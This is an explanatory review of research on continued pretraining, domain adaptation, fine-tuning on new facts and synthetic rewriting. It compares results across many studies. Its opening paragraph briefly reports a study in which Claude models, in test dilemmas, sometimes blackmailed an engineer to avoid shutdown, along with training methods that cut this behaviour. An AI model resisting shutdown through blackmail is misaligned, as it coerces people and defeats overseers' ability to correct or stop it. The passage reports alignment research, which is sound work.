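The effects of beneficial training do not always spread as far. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also improved behaviour in situations unlike the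 training data.

About 3 million tokens of the advice also improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of cases like the test, according to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, Clauday's summary of the work. In another comparison, training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to the same responses reduced it to 3%.

The documents and stories resemble the raw text of continued pretraining, while the advice consists of ordinary fine-tuning examples. Both generalized, so broad effects don't require raw text. Similarity to the test can't fully explain the results, because the cases most like the test weren't the most efficient way to improve the score. The added reasoning may have helped by giving the model a principle that applies to other situations, whereas an example without reasoning shows only what to do in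 one.

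## How much does continued pretraining improve results in a new domain?

Continued pretraining can raise scores by several points when a model's original pretraining included little of the domain's language and there are few labelled examples for the task. When a recent model's pretraining already covered the subject, the gain is usually small, and careful comparisons often show none.

### Eight tasks in four domains

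Gururangan and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work refers to. They started from RoBERTa, a model pretrained on about 160 gigabytes of English text, and continued its pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles and Amazon reviews. The corpora ranged from 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens, and each run made roughly one pass through its corpus. They then fine-tuned the original model and the adapted ones on two classification tasks from each domain. So the experiment tests continued pretraining as a step before fine-tuning, not as an alternative to it.

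The table shows F1 scores averaged over five random seeds. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and balances the share of the model's predictions for a label that are right against the share of true cases it finds.

| Task (domain) | Labelled examples | RoBERTa | After matching domain | After unrelated domain | After task's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations (biomedical) | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
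| Sentence roles in trial abstracts (biomedical) | about 180,000 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Citation intent (computer science) | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Relations between terms (computer science) | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| Partisan articles (news) | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| Topics (news) | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Helpfulness (reviews) | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
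| Film sentiment (reviews) | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

The largest gain was on citation intent, the task of classifying why one paper cites another, where the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4. The score on news topics stayed at 93.9. The average gain over all eight tasks was 2.8 points, but it falls to 1.4 without citation intent. That task has only 139 test examples, and the unadapted model's score on it had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between seeds. The partisan news task has just 65 test articles and similar variation between seeds, so its gain of 1.6 points is weak evidence of improvement.

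To check whether more training on any text would help, Gururangan and colleagues also tested each task with a model adapted to an unrelated domain. For the biomedical tasks, for example, they used the model that had continued its pretraining on Amazon reviews. These mismatched models did worse than the matched ones on every task, and worse than plain RoBERTa on five of the eight. On the two computer science tasks, however, a model adapted to news beat RoBERTa, by 3.4 points on citation intent and 1.9 on relations between terms. Perhaps a quarter of the matched model's 12-point gain on citation intent therefore had nothing to do with computer science, though the noise on that task makes that fraction uncertain.

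### Can vocabulary overlap predict the gain?

Before training anything, Gururangan and colleagues estimated how familiar each domain would be to RoBERTa. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words in a sample from each domain, leaving out very common words such as "the", and calculated the share that two lists had in common:

overlap(A, B) = (number of words on both lists) / 10,000

News and reviews share 40% of their frequent words. RoBERTa's original corpus isn't public, so the researchers approximated it with text from similar sources. The vocabulary of this text overlapped strongly with that of news and reviews, and much less with that of the two kinds of scientific paper. The researchers expected continued pretraining to help more where the overlap was lower. The results fit this expectation, with an average gain of 4.7 points on the four tasks about papers and 0.9 on the other four.

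The validation losses mostly fit this pattern. Continued pretraining lowered the loss on biomedical papers from 1.32 to 0.99 and on computer science papers from 1.63 to 1.34. The drop on reviews was smaller, from 2.10 to 1.93, and the loss on news rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16. Before continued pretraining, RoBERTa's loss was highest on reviews, even though their vocabulary was similar to that of its original training data. Reviews are probably hard to predict, so a high loss doesn't by itself show that a model needs more training on a domain.

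However, the number of labelled examples predicts the gains about as well as vocabulary does. The four tasks with at most 5,000 examples gained 5.0 points on average, and the four larger ones gained 0.6. Three of the four small tasks are also about scientific papers, so the two explanations are hard to separate by comparing tasks. Gururangan and colleagues also varied the number of labels within one task, on trial abstracts, which kept the domain and vocabulary the same. Continued pretraining added 0.4 points when they used all the labelled sentences and 3.2 points, from 79.3 to 82.5, when they used only 500. Continued pretraining seems to supply some of what a model would otherwise learn from labels, so a team with plenty of labels may have little to gain from it.

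Word lists, like the token frequencies that Liu and colleagues compared, don't capture new facts or new senses of old words. Gururangan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a related measure failed to predict how well BERT would do on different genres of an inference dataset. Calculating overlap takes little compute and can identify a domain that is obviously foreign to the model, but high overlap doesn't rule out a benefit from continued pretraining.

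### Training on the task's own text

Gururangan and colleagues tested task-adaptive pretraining, which takes less compute than training on a whole domain corpus. They trained RoBERTa for 100 passes over the unlabelled texts of each task's training set, hiding different words each time. This gave better scores than the unadapted model on all eight tasks, and better scores than training on the much larger domain corpus on five. Training first on the domain and then on the task's text gave the best score on seven tasks.

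Continued pretraining on a task's own text helps less when the training set is very small. For a task with 500 labelled sentences from trial abstracts, training on the task's 80 kilobytes of text was nearly 60 times faster than training on the 47-gigabyte biomedical corpus. But it improved the score by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the full corpus. Adding the 500 most similar sentences from the biomedical corpus for each task sentence raised the gain to 2.4 points. On citation intent, this kind of selection scored 75.5, matching training on all of the computer science papers. Unlabelled text collected in the same way as the task's own examples worked best. With about 180,000 such sentences, the trial task reached 83.4, compared with 82.5 for the full domain corpus.

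Pretraining on the narrower text of a single task may not help when the text shifts. When Gururangan and colleagues pretrained a model on the trial abstracts and then fine-tuned it on chemical–protein relations, it scored 80.4, below both a model pretrained on the relation task's own text (82.6) and plain RoBERTa (81.9). A model pretrained on the relation task's text and fine-tuned on the trial abstracts scored 87.1, about level with plain RoBERTa. In computer science, swapping texts lowered the score by 3.3 points on citation intent and 0.2 on relations between terms, but both scores stayed above plain RoBERTa's. Both biomedical tasks draw on research papers, so even a small shift within one domain removed the benefit there. A model pretrained only on one hospital's notes could have the same problem at another hospital.

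### Do the gains survive in newer models?

RoBERTa was pretrained on far less text than current models, which train on tens of trillions of tokens and have probably already seen much of any public corpus in a specialized domain. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether medical adaptation still helps. It compared seven published medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the exact models their developers had started from, using 13 sets of medical questions.

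Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, so they searched for the best prompt for each model separately:

1. Generate 10 prompt formats and add a hand-written one.
2. Draw 10 sets of three worked examples from the training questions.
3. Try all 110 combinations on validation questions and keep the best.
4. Run the model on the test questions with that prompt.
5. Resample the test questions 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models.

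A medical model counted as winning a comparison only if the whole interval was above zero. The medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

Jeong and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion with a less careful comparison. In tests without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of the time. That figure rose to 70.5% when they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty. The prompts can differ in trivial ways, such as whether asterisks or hash marks set off the word "Question". Many developers of medical models had used a single fixed prompt and no significance test, so their reported gains may be partly an artefact of how they tested.

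The loss rate depends partly on format, because an answer is marked wrong if the model puts it in the wrong form, for example by repeating the whole list of options. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to answer letters, the medical models' losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while their wins stayed at about 11%. Many of the losses therefore reflect trouble with the format and don't show that medical training damaged the models' knowledge. The low win rate is more reliable because it barely changed with the format.

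The seven models also didn't all undergo continued pretraining as the field usually defines it. One model's training data included ordinary chatbot conversations and exam questions, and the developers of two others never disclosed theirs. But the other four were trained mainly on research papers, in some cases with clinical guidelines, and they did no better, winning about 12% of their comparisons and losing half. All their wins came from BioMistral-7B, which started from an early Mistral model and still scored fairly low.

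Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models had already learned from PubMed, the database of biomedical papers that most of the medical models were trained on. This is plausible, since open pretraining collections often include PubMed, but they didn't test it. Testing it would require a base model known not to have been trained on those papers.

### A new subject in a new language

Gains were larger when the language changed as well. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, adapted three general models to German medicine. They had a language model label about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not, trained a small classifier on the labels, and used the classifier to pick 7.3 million medical pages from a crawl of 428 million. After training each model on this text twice, they merged its weights with those of the original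 chat model to restore its ability to follow instructions.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The scores are average percentages on four German sets of medical multiple-choice questions, with standard errors of 1.5 to 1.7 points. The two smaller models clearly improved, but the largest model's gain of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

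One reason these models gained so much more than the ones Jeong and colleagues tested may be that their original training included less medical writing in German than in English. If so, they might have learned new medicine or only the German for medicine they already knew, and we can't tell which from the scores. BioMistral, which trained mainly on English papers, averaged 43.6 on the same German questions, which hints that English medical text doesn't help much in German. But its developers built it on an older version of Mistral 7B than the one in the table, which may partly explain its low score. Doll and colleagues also report that training on medical pages helped more than training on unfiltered text. But they didn't search for the best prompt for each model, so some of the gain could disappear with better prompts, as gains did in Jeong and colleagues' comparisons.

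In a second study by the same group, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. To compare open-ended answers, they gave 216 medical prompts to each adapted model and its original, and had another language model judge which answer was better.

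They fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off to each model's results. In its usual form, the gain after t tokens is

gain(t) = G (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where G is the eventual gain and τ sets the speed. The gain reaches 90% of G when t = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. The median model reached that point after 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for knowledge. On a knowledge curve with that median, a model at 1.7 billion tokens has about two thirds of its eventual gain. Someone who stopped training when the judge's scores levelled off would therefore lose about a third of the new knowledge, though the model would have learned a good deal by then.

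The early improvement seems to have been largely stylistic. When the judge scored qualities separately, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving until training ended. Doll and colleagues also checked this without the judge, by measuring how far the mix of tokens in a model's answers had moved from the original model's. A median of 1.9 billion training tokens produced 90% of the total shift, close to the figure for preferences.

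The difference in speed is only a tendency: preferences levelled off first in five of the six models with usable curves for both measures (p = 0.06). The results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which doctors wrote scoring criteria, were more worrying. On 180 of these conversations, mostly machine-translated into German, only two of the eight adapted models scored higher than their originals, and those two had the clearest gains in knowledge. A judge's preference for an adapted model over its original is therefore weak evidence that its medical answers have improved.

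It isn't clear whether larger models gain less. The 24-billion-parameter model gained least in the first German study. But Doll and colleagues cite a study by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, which adapted Qwen2.5 models to Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text and found that specialising helped larger models more at equal compute. The two results may not conflict, because the Portuguese study tested models only up to 14 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted the answers.

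### Continuing a model or starting again

If a domain is unusual enough, it might make sense to pretrain a new model on domain text alone instead of starting from a general one. Peña and Herbold (2026) compared the two options in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*. Their corpus had 18.5 billion tokens of programmers' prose, such as bug reports and forum questions, with the code masked. They continued the pretraining of 16 models with 108 million to 7.2 billion parameters, and trained 12 of the same designs from random weights. They then fine-tuned every model on 20 tasks, including telling bug reports from feature requests.

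With 3.3 billion tokens of training per model, continued pretraining raised scores by 1.9 points on average over the original models, while models trained from scratch scored 9.4 points below the originals on average. Both averages depend heavily on a few models. The from-scratch versions of BERT large and RoBERTa large collapsed to about 21%, and without them the average deficit is 3.5 points. Three models with poor starting scores account for most of the gain from continued pretraining, and the other 13 gained only 0.5 points on average.

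Two of those three were again BERT large and RoBERTa large, whose original versions scored far below the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models. A larger model with the same pretraining shouldn't have learned less about bug reports, so the fine-tuning probably failed on some tasks. In that case, part of the apparent domain gain came from continued pretraining making the weights easier to fine-tune. The study used a single random seed, so its results can't rule this out.

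The smaller RoBERTa gained 1.9 points, in line with the typical gains that Gururangan and colleagues found. The two Llama 3.2 models, the most recent of the general next-token models, lost 0.1 and 0.3 points. Broad pretraining may leave less to add, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the four GPT-2 models date from 2019 and changed by only −0.9 to 1.5 points. Peña and Herbold also used a low maximum learning rate of 0.00001 for every run, which may have limited the gains from continued pretraining and probably hurt the models that started from random weights even more.

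Training from scratch was competitive with continued pretraining only for small models with more text. After 11.7 billion tokens, the smaller RoBERTa scored 73.3% from scratch and 73.5% with continued pretraining, both above the original model's 71.1%. Other researchers have found training from scratch better when there is enough domain text. The best-known example is PubMedBERT, a BERT-style model trained only on biomedical papers. The software results give no evidence that this would work for models as large as current ones, where general pretraining contributes much more than text from any one domain could replace.

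### When the vocabulary splits words badly

One possible advantage of training a model from scratch is that it can have its own vocabulary. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from the frequent character sequences in a sample of text, and it splits words that were rare in that sample into pieces. A general tokenizer might cut "pneumothorax", the medical term for a collapsed lung, into "pne", "um", "oth" and "orax", none of which conveys the word's meaning.

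Bad splits make the text longer, so it takes more computation and fills more of the model's context window. The 5.1 billion words in the German medical corpus become 9.5 billion Qwen2.5 tokens, or about 1.9 tokens per word. The model must also assemble a split word's meaning from its pieces before it can use that meaning.

Ordinary continued pretraining keeps the tokenizer, so it can't shorten the text. It can teach the model which pieces belong together. The probability of a whole word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

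p(word) = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2 | piece 1) × p(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a general model gives the four pieces of "pneumothorax" probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. The whole word then has a probability of 0.051, the product of the four. If further training raises the last three to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, the word's probability rises to 0.093, close to the first piece's 0.1. After enough training, the model predicts the later pieces with almost complete certainty, so splitting the word reduces accuracy very little.

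This example also shows why losses per token aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers. If a word has a probability of 0.093, the loss per token is 2.37 when the word is one token but only 0.59 when it is split into four. The model that splits the word badly looks four times better, even though both models give the word the same probability. To compare them fairly, one has to divide the total loss by the number of words or characters.

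The alternative is to add domain words to the vocabulary. Each new token needs a new vector in the embedding table and another in the prediction layer, and the model has to learn both through training. People often start them at the average of the vectors for the pieces the word was previously split into. Adding tokens therefore lets the model represent the same text with fewer tokens, but increases the need for further training.

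There is little direct evidence on how much the vocabulary matters in practice. Peña and Herbold kept each model's own tokenizer when they continued its pretraining, and built new tokenizers from software text for the models they trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch did worse despite their better-suited vocabulary, but they also lacked general pretraining, so the separate effect of the vocabulary is unknown. In the German study, Mistral 7B gained 6.6 points with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Qwen2.5 7B gained 5.8 points with 152,000, so a small vocabulary at least didn't prevent a large gain.

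### Gains that appear only after fine-tuning

In most of their comparisons, Jeong and colleagues tested models straight after adaptation, while Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs before testing. This difference matters because extra pretraining can improve a model in ways that tests run before fine-tuning don't show.

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They tested each copy with four worked examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples and tested it again. On natural language inference, the scores before fine-tuning stayed flat throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, later copies did better than earlier ones, up to roughly step 424,000, so the model had been learning something useful for the task even while its scores before fine-tuning stayed flat. On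 HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the scores improved during pretraining, and fine-tuning added nothing.

A likely reason is that a test score depends both on what the model has learned and on whether it can give the answer in the form the test wants. A model that can't produce that form scores near chance however much it has learned. Fine-tuning teaches the form, so the score can then reflect what the model learned in pretraining. Similarly, probes of BERT found plenty of grammatical information that the model needed fine-tuning to use. Sun and Dredze studied more pretraining on general text, in one small model, and leave open whether the same is true of domain text.

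*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that continued pretraining helps when fine-tuning follows it. Jeong and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune medical models and their base models on each set of questions. On medical knowledge, the medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons with their base models and lost none. The four that had trained mainly on papers won 11 of 16. BioMedGPT-LM-7B had lost 92% of its comparisons when it answered from worked examples, but it won three out of four after fine-tuning, so its training on papers had been of some use. The average improvement across all the models was still only 1.6 points, and models built on the newer Llama 3 won less often than those built on Llama 2.

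Fine-tuning after continued pretraining doesn't always bring out a benefit. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tried to specialize a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in statistics. The plain pretrained version never learned to reason well about statistics, even after they instruction-tuned it extensively. They succeeded when they started from the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Meta's training was presumably far more thorough than a small team could manage, which would explain why both German studies also began with chat models and merged them back afterwards.

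Scores before fine-tuning can also make adaptation look more effective than it is. Jeong and colleagues compared Clinical Camel, a 70-billion-parameter medical model based on Llama 2, with plain Llama 2 on eight sets of questions about real clinical notes. Without worked examples, Clinical Camel won on seven. Its training had included conversations, whereas plain Llama 2 had never learned to answer questions in a set form. On the three sets short enough to allow worked examples, Clinical Camel won none and lost two. After both models were fine-tuned, they tied on all eight.

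The other medical models did little better on the notes. Across all ten models in the extended study, 91% of the comparisons on clinical notes were ties after fine-tuning. Most of these models had been trained on published papers, which use full sentences, whereas doctors use abbreviations in notes to colleagues. Training on the papers helped a little with exam questions but hardly at all with clinical notes.

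## How can a model learn new facts and keep up with later text?

Further training can teach a model new facts, but it works well only if the training text states each fact many times in different ways. A small set of questions and answers teaches new facts slowly and can damage the model's recall of facts it has already learned. In most of the experiments so far, fine-tuning could build on something the model had learned in pretraining, but pretraining teaches a model nothing about a part number that isn't on any web page or an election held after the training data ends.

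Later text brings new facts, but it can also change which answer is right for a familiar kind of text. In that case, new labelled examples help more than continued pretraining.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on 6,142 short questions, such as where a person was born or who founded a company. To find out which facts the model already had, they first asked it each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and updated all the model's weights for 50 passes over the data.

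The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell. The test questions were about other people and places, so the training data didn't contain their answers. The fall in accuracy therefore means the model gave false answers to questions it could previously answer.

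A linear fit describes the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the training set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

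Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. On the test facts that the original model had recalled most reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, so training on questions about where places are could make answers about who wrote a book less accurate.

Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoids most of this damage, but then the model doesn't learn the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted, even after 50 passes through the training data, but it declined to answer more than 40% of all the questions.

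They conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. The experiment supports the second claim more directly than the first. It tested one model on short questions and didn't test whether continued pretraining on the same facts would have done less damage.

### Why new facts damage old ones

A replication with newer models shows that most of the damage is avoidable. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, peaked at 93% accuracy on other known facts, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. Its accuracy stayed at 96% when the training set contained only known facts.

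Their remedy, self-distillation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune for one pass on known facts only, so that the model learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of this model as the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for drifting away from the teacher's predictions.

The total loss in the third step is

L = L(next) + λ KL(teacher, model)

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well as before.

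Limiting how the weights could change worked much less well than self-distillation. LoRA at several ranks and penalties on how far the weights moved left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Evidently, even a small or low-rank change can damage a model's knowledge of old facts. Training only the attention weights protected that knowledge, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

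To find the cause of the damage, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both cases. After a million invented facts, accuracy on old facts had dropped by 39 points with the blended names and by at most 4 with the codes. In a smaller run, the blended names also moved the middle-layer representations of real places about twice as far from their starting point as the codes did.

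Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place has a vector k, each country has a vector u, and the memory is a matrix W, the sum of the products ukᵀ for all stored facts. The score of a country for a given place is uᵀWk. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds roughly ηu(Greece)k(Bergadena)ᵀ to W, where η is the learning rate. If u has length 1, Greece's score for Milan then rises by

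η × k(Bergadena)·k(Milan)

If the two places have similar vectors, Greece may overtake Italy as the answer for Milan. If the vectors are perpendicular, Milan's scores don't change.

The theory correctly predicts the order of the results, but not their size. Before fine-tuning, the blended names had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to real cities, and the codes had 0.45. With 10,000 invented facts, the blended names led to a loss of 10.3 points and the codes to a loss of 2.1, a much wider gap. Two other kinds of name fell between these in both similarity and points lost.

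Gekhman and colleagues had favoured a different explanation, that training on unknown facts teaches the model to answer whether or not it has the information. The experiment with codes is evidence against this, because learning the codes rewarded unsupported answers just as much but did little harm. It doesn't rule the explanation out, though, because a model could also learn to guess only when it sees a code.

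### Why one statement is not enough

A model that retains old facts may still be unable to use new ones. If it learns to predict one sentence, it may learn the fact only in that wording. A model that has read "A is B" often can't complete "B is …", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Well-known facts don't have this problem because they appear on the web in thousands of wordings, but a company's manual may state a fact only once.

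Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to create this variety artificially. Their source was 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens in total, far less than people normally use for continued pretraining. Their method, EntiGraph, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
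2. For every pair and every group of three entities, the language model writes a text about how they are related in that document.
3. The new texts together form the training corpus.
4. The model that is to learn the facts continues its pretraining on this corpus, with some general text mixed in.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. GPT-4 Turbo turned the 1.3 million source tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many.

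Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this corpus, then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each, without showing it the documents. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph, and Yang and colleagues stopped producing them at 38 million tokens because the gains were growing so slowly.

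GPT-4 Turbo may have added some knowledge of its own, since it had probably been trained on some of these documents. That can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, less than the much smaller model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's texts.

Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling of the corpus added about the same number of points. Yang and colleagues explain this by treating knowledge as a network of links. A document might state a link between A and B and another between B and C, while leaving the link between A and C for the reader to work out. EntiGraph writes out such implied links. Their formula for accuracy after t synthetic texts is

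accuracy(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the source states outright, and C is the share that a reader could deduce from it. Among the deducible links, μₖ is the proportion of kind k, and aₖ is the chance that one new text covers a given link of that kind. Suppose this chance is 1 in 100 for one link and 1 in 10,000 for another. After 500 texts, the first has a 0.7% chance of still being missing and the second a 95% chance. Common links therefore appear early, rare ones take far more text, and accuracy eventually levels off because rewriting can't add facts that don't follow from the source.

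### Better ways to rewrite

Later researchers have mostly tried to make the rewrites more varied. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model propose its own strategies for studying each document, such as making a timeline or inventing an analogy, and then apply each one to produce new text. They compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

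| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, designed for the test | 66.3% |
| No training, but article in the prompt | 65.9% |

The trained model answered about as well from memory as the original model did with the article in its prompt. This comparison makes the training look somewhat better than it was, because the original model was weak at answering from a supplied article. A larger chat model with the articles in its prompt scored 90.6%. On financial reports, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, Active Reading reached at most 27%, while the untrained model scored 44% with the reports in its prompt.

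Simple methods may be enough. In *SPA*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), seven fixed prompts, asking for, say, a case study, a discussion or a teacher's explanation, matched or beat more complicated pipelines. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 3,200 texts from each of 200 Wikipedia passages, about 120 million tokens in all, and then trained on them. Its accuracy without the passages in the prompt rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, compared with 91.4% when they were included. Since the model wrote its own training text, the gain can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

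Several methods had similar scores in that test. Active Reading reached 90.3%, plain questions and answers 89.6% and paraphrases 86.9%. SPA's lead of about a point over Active Reading could be chance with only 974 questions, so at this scale the amount of varied text seems to matter more than the exact method of generating it. A method that used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model did best with small amounts of text but levelled off at only 74.2%, and Tang and colleagues found that its outputs had become highly repetitive.

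Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, got the best results by combining the formats of fine-tuning and continued pretraining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens, half from rewritten documents and half from questions with explained answers. Accuracy levelled off with either format alone but kept improving with the mixture, reaching 67.0% on the questions that Yang and colleagues had used. Focusing each rewritten document on a particular question raised accuracy to 68.2%.

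The questions seem to help in two ways. When Han and colleagues replaced them with questions from an unrelated medical dataset, the mixture still worked better than rewritten documents alone, so some of the benefit came from learning how to recall facts in general. Questions about the right documents worked better still, which suggests that the model also learned the facts from them. The model learned poorly from questions whose answers had no explanations. This may be why Lin and colleagues found questions and answers so much less effective than Active Reading, though Han and colleagues offer it only as a guess.

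Larger models would need less text to match retrieval, which looks up passages when a question arrives. Han and colleagues fitted curves to shorter runs and estimated that a 14-billion-parameter model would need about 102 times the original number of tokens, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model about 813 times the original number.

Learning many documents at once is harder. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, still less than 2% of Wikipedia, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. They fixed this by making the training more like pretraining, with a learning rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.00001 and much more general text. The model then regained its earlier accuracy with the same number of steps on the original articles, although those steps were now only 2.5% of the run. Because Lin and colleagues also added rewrites of other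 Wikipedia articles, the result doesn't show how much the general text contributed. But it suggests that settings that work for a few hundred documents may fail for a whole field.

### Looking facts up instead

With retrieval, a model doesn't need to store new facts in its weights. A search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so an update requires only changing the documents. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the original Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% with retrieval. After EntiGraph training, it scored 56.2% without retrieval and 62.6% with it. With the mixed training by Han and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher from training alone (68.2%) than from retrieval alone (65.3%), and highest with both (69.7%). Across two models and three sets of documents, their training beat retrieval in five of six cases, and the combination beat retrieval in all six.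 Yang and colleagues' search found the right article for 99.6% of questions, and GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt, so much of the remaining gap was probably due to how well the smaller model read.

### New labels or new text

The findings of two large studies seem to conflict on whether continued pretraining helps a model handle later text. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, found that it helped little. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and tested it on another, using eight tasks involving tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. In some runs, they continued its pretraining on unlabelled text from a chosen period before fine-tuning.

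The table shows F1 scores for two tasks on test data from the most recent period. The first task is identifying the party of the American politician who wrote a tweet, with old labels from 2015 and recent ones from 2020. The second is classifying terms in computer science papers, with old labels from 1980–1999 and recent ones from 2010–2016.

| Training | Party | Scientific terms |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 48.4 | 57.2 |
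| Recent text, then old labels | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| Recent labels | 78.0 | 72.5 |
| Recent text, then recent labels | 78.3 | 76.0 |

Trained on the old labels, the party classifier did no better than guessing on 2020 tweets. Continued pretraining on 2020 tweets added 2.4 points, while new labels added almost 30. Continued pretraining looks more useful for the scientific terms, though the date of the text made little difference. Text from 1980–1999 raised the score to 66.4, almost as high as recent text did, so the gain came mainly from training on scientific papers.

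The date of the text mattered more for predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews. With old labels, the score on 2019 reviews was 58.3, and it rose to 60.1 after training on 2014 text or 62.3 after training on 2019 text. Using old labels also lowered the score less on this task than on the others.

It makes sense that unlabelled tweets couldn't repair the party classifier. A tweet attacking "the administration" probably came from a Republican in 2015 and a Democrat in 2020, and more tweets without labels wouldn't necessarily reveal that change. The balance of labels also changed, from more than two Republican tweets for each Democratic one in 2015 to the reverse by 2020.

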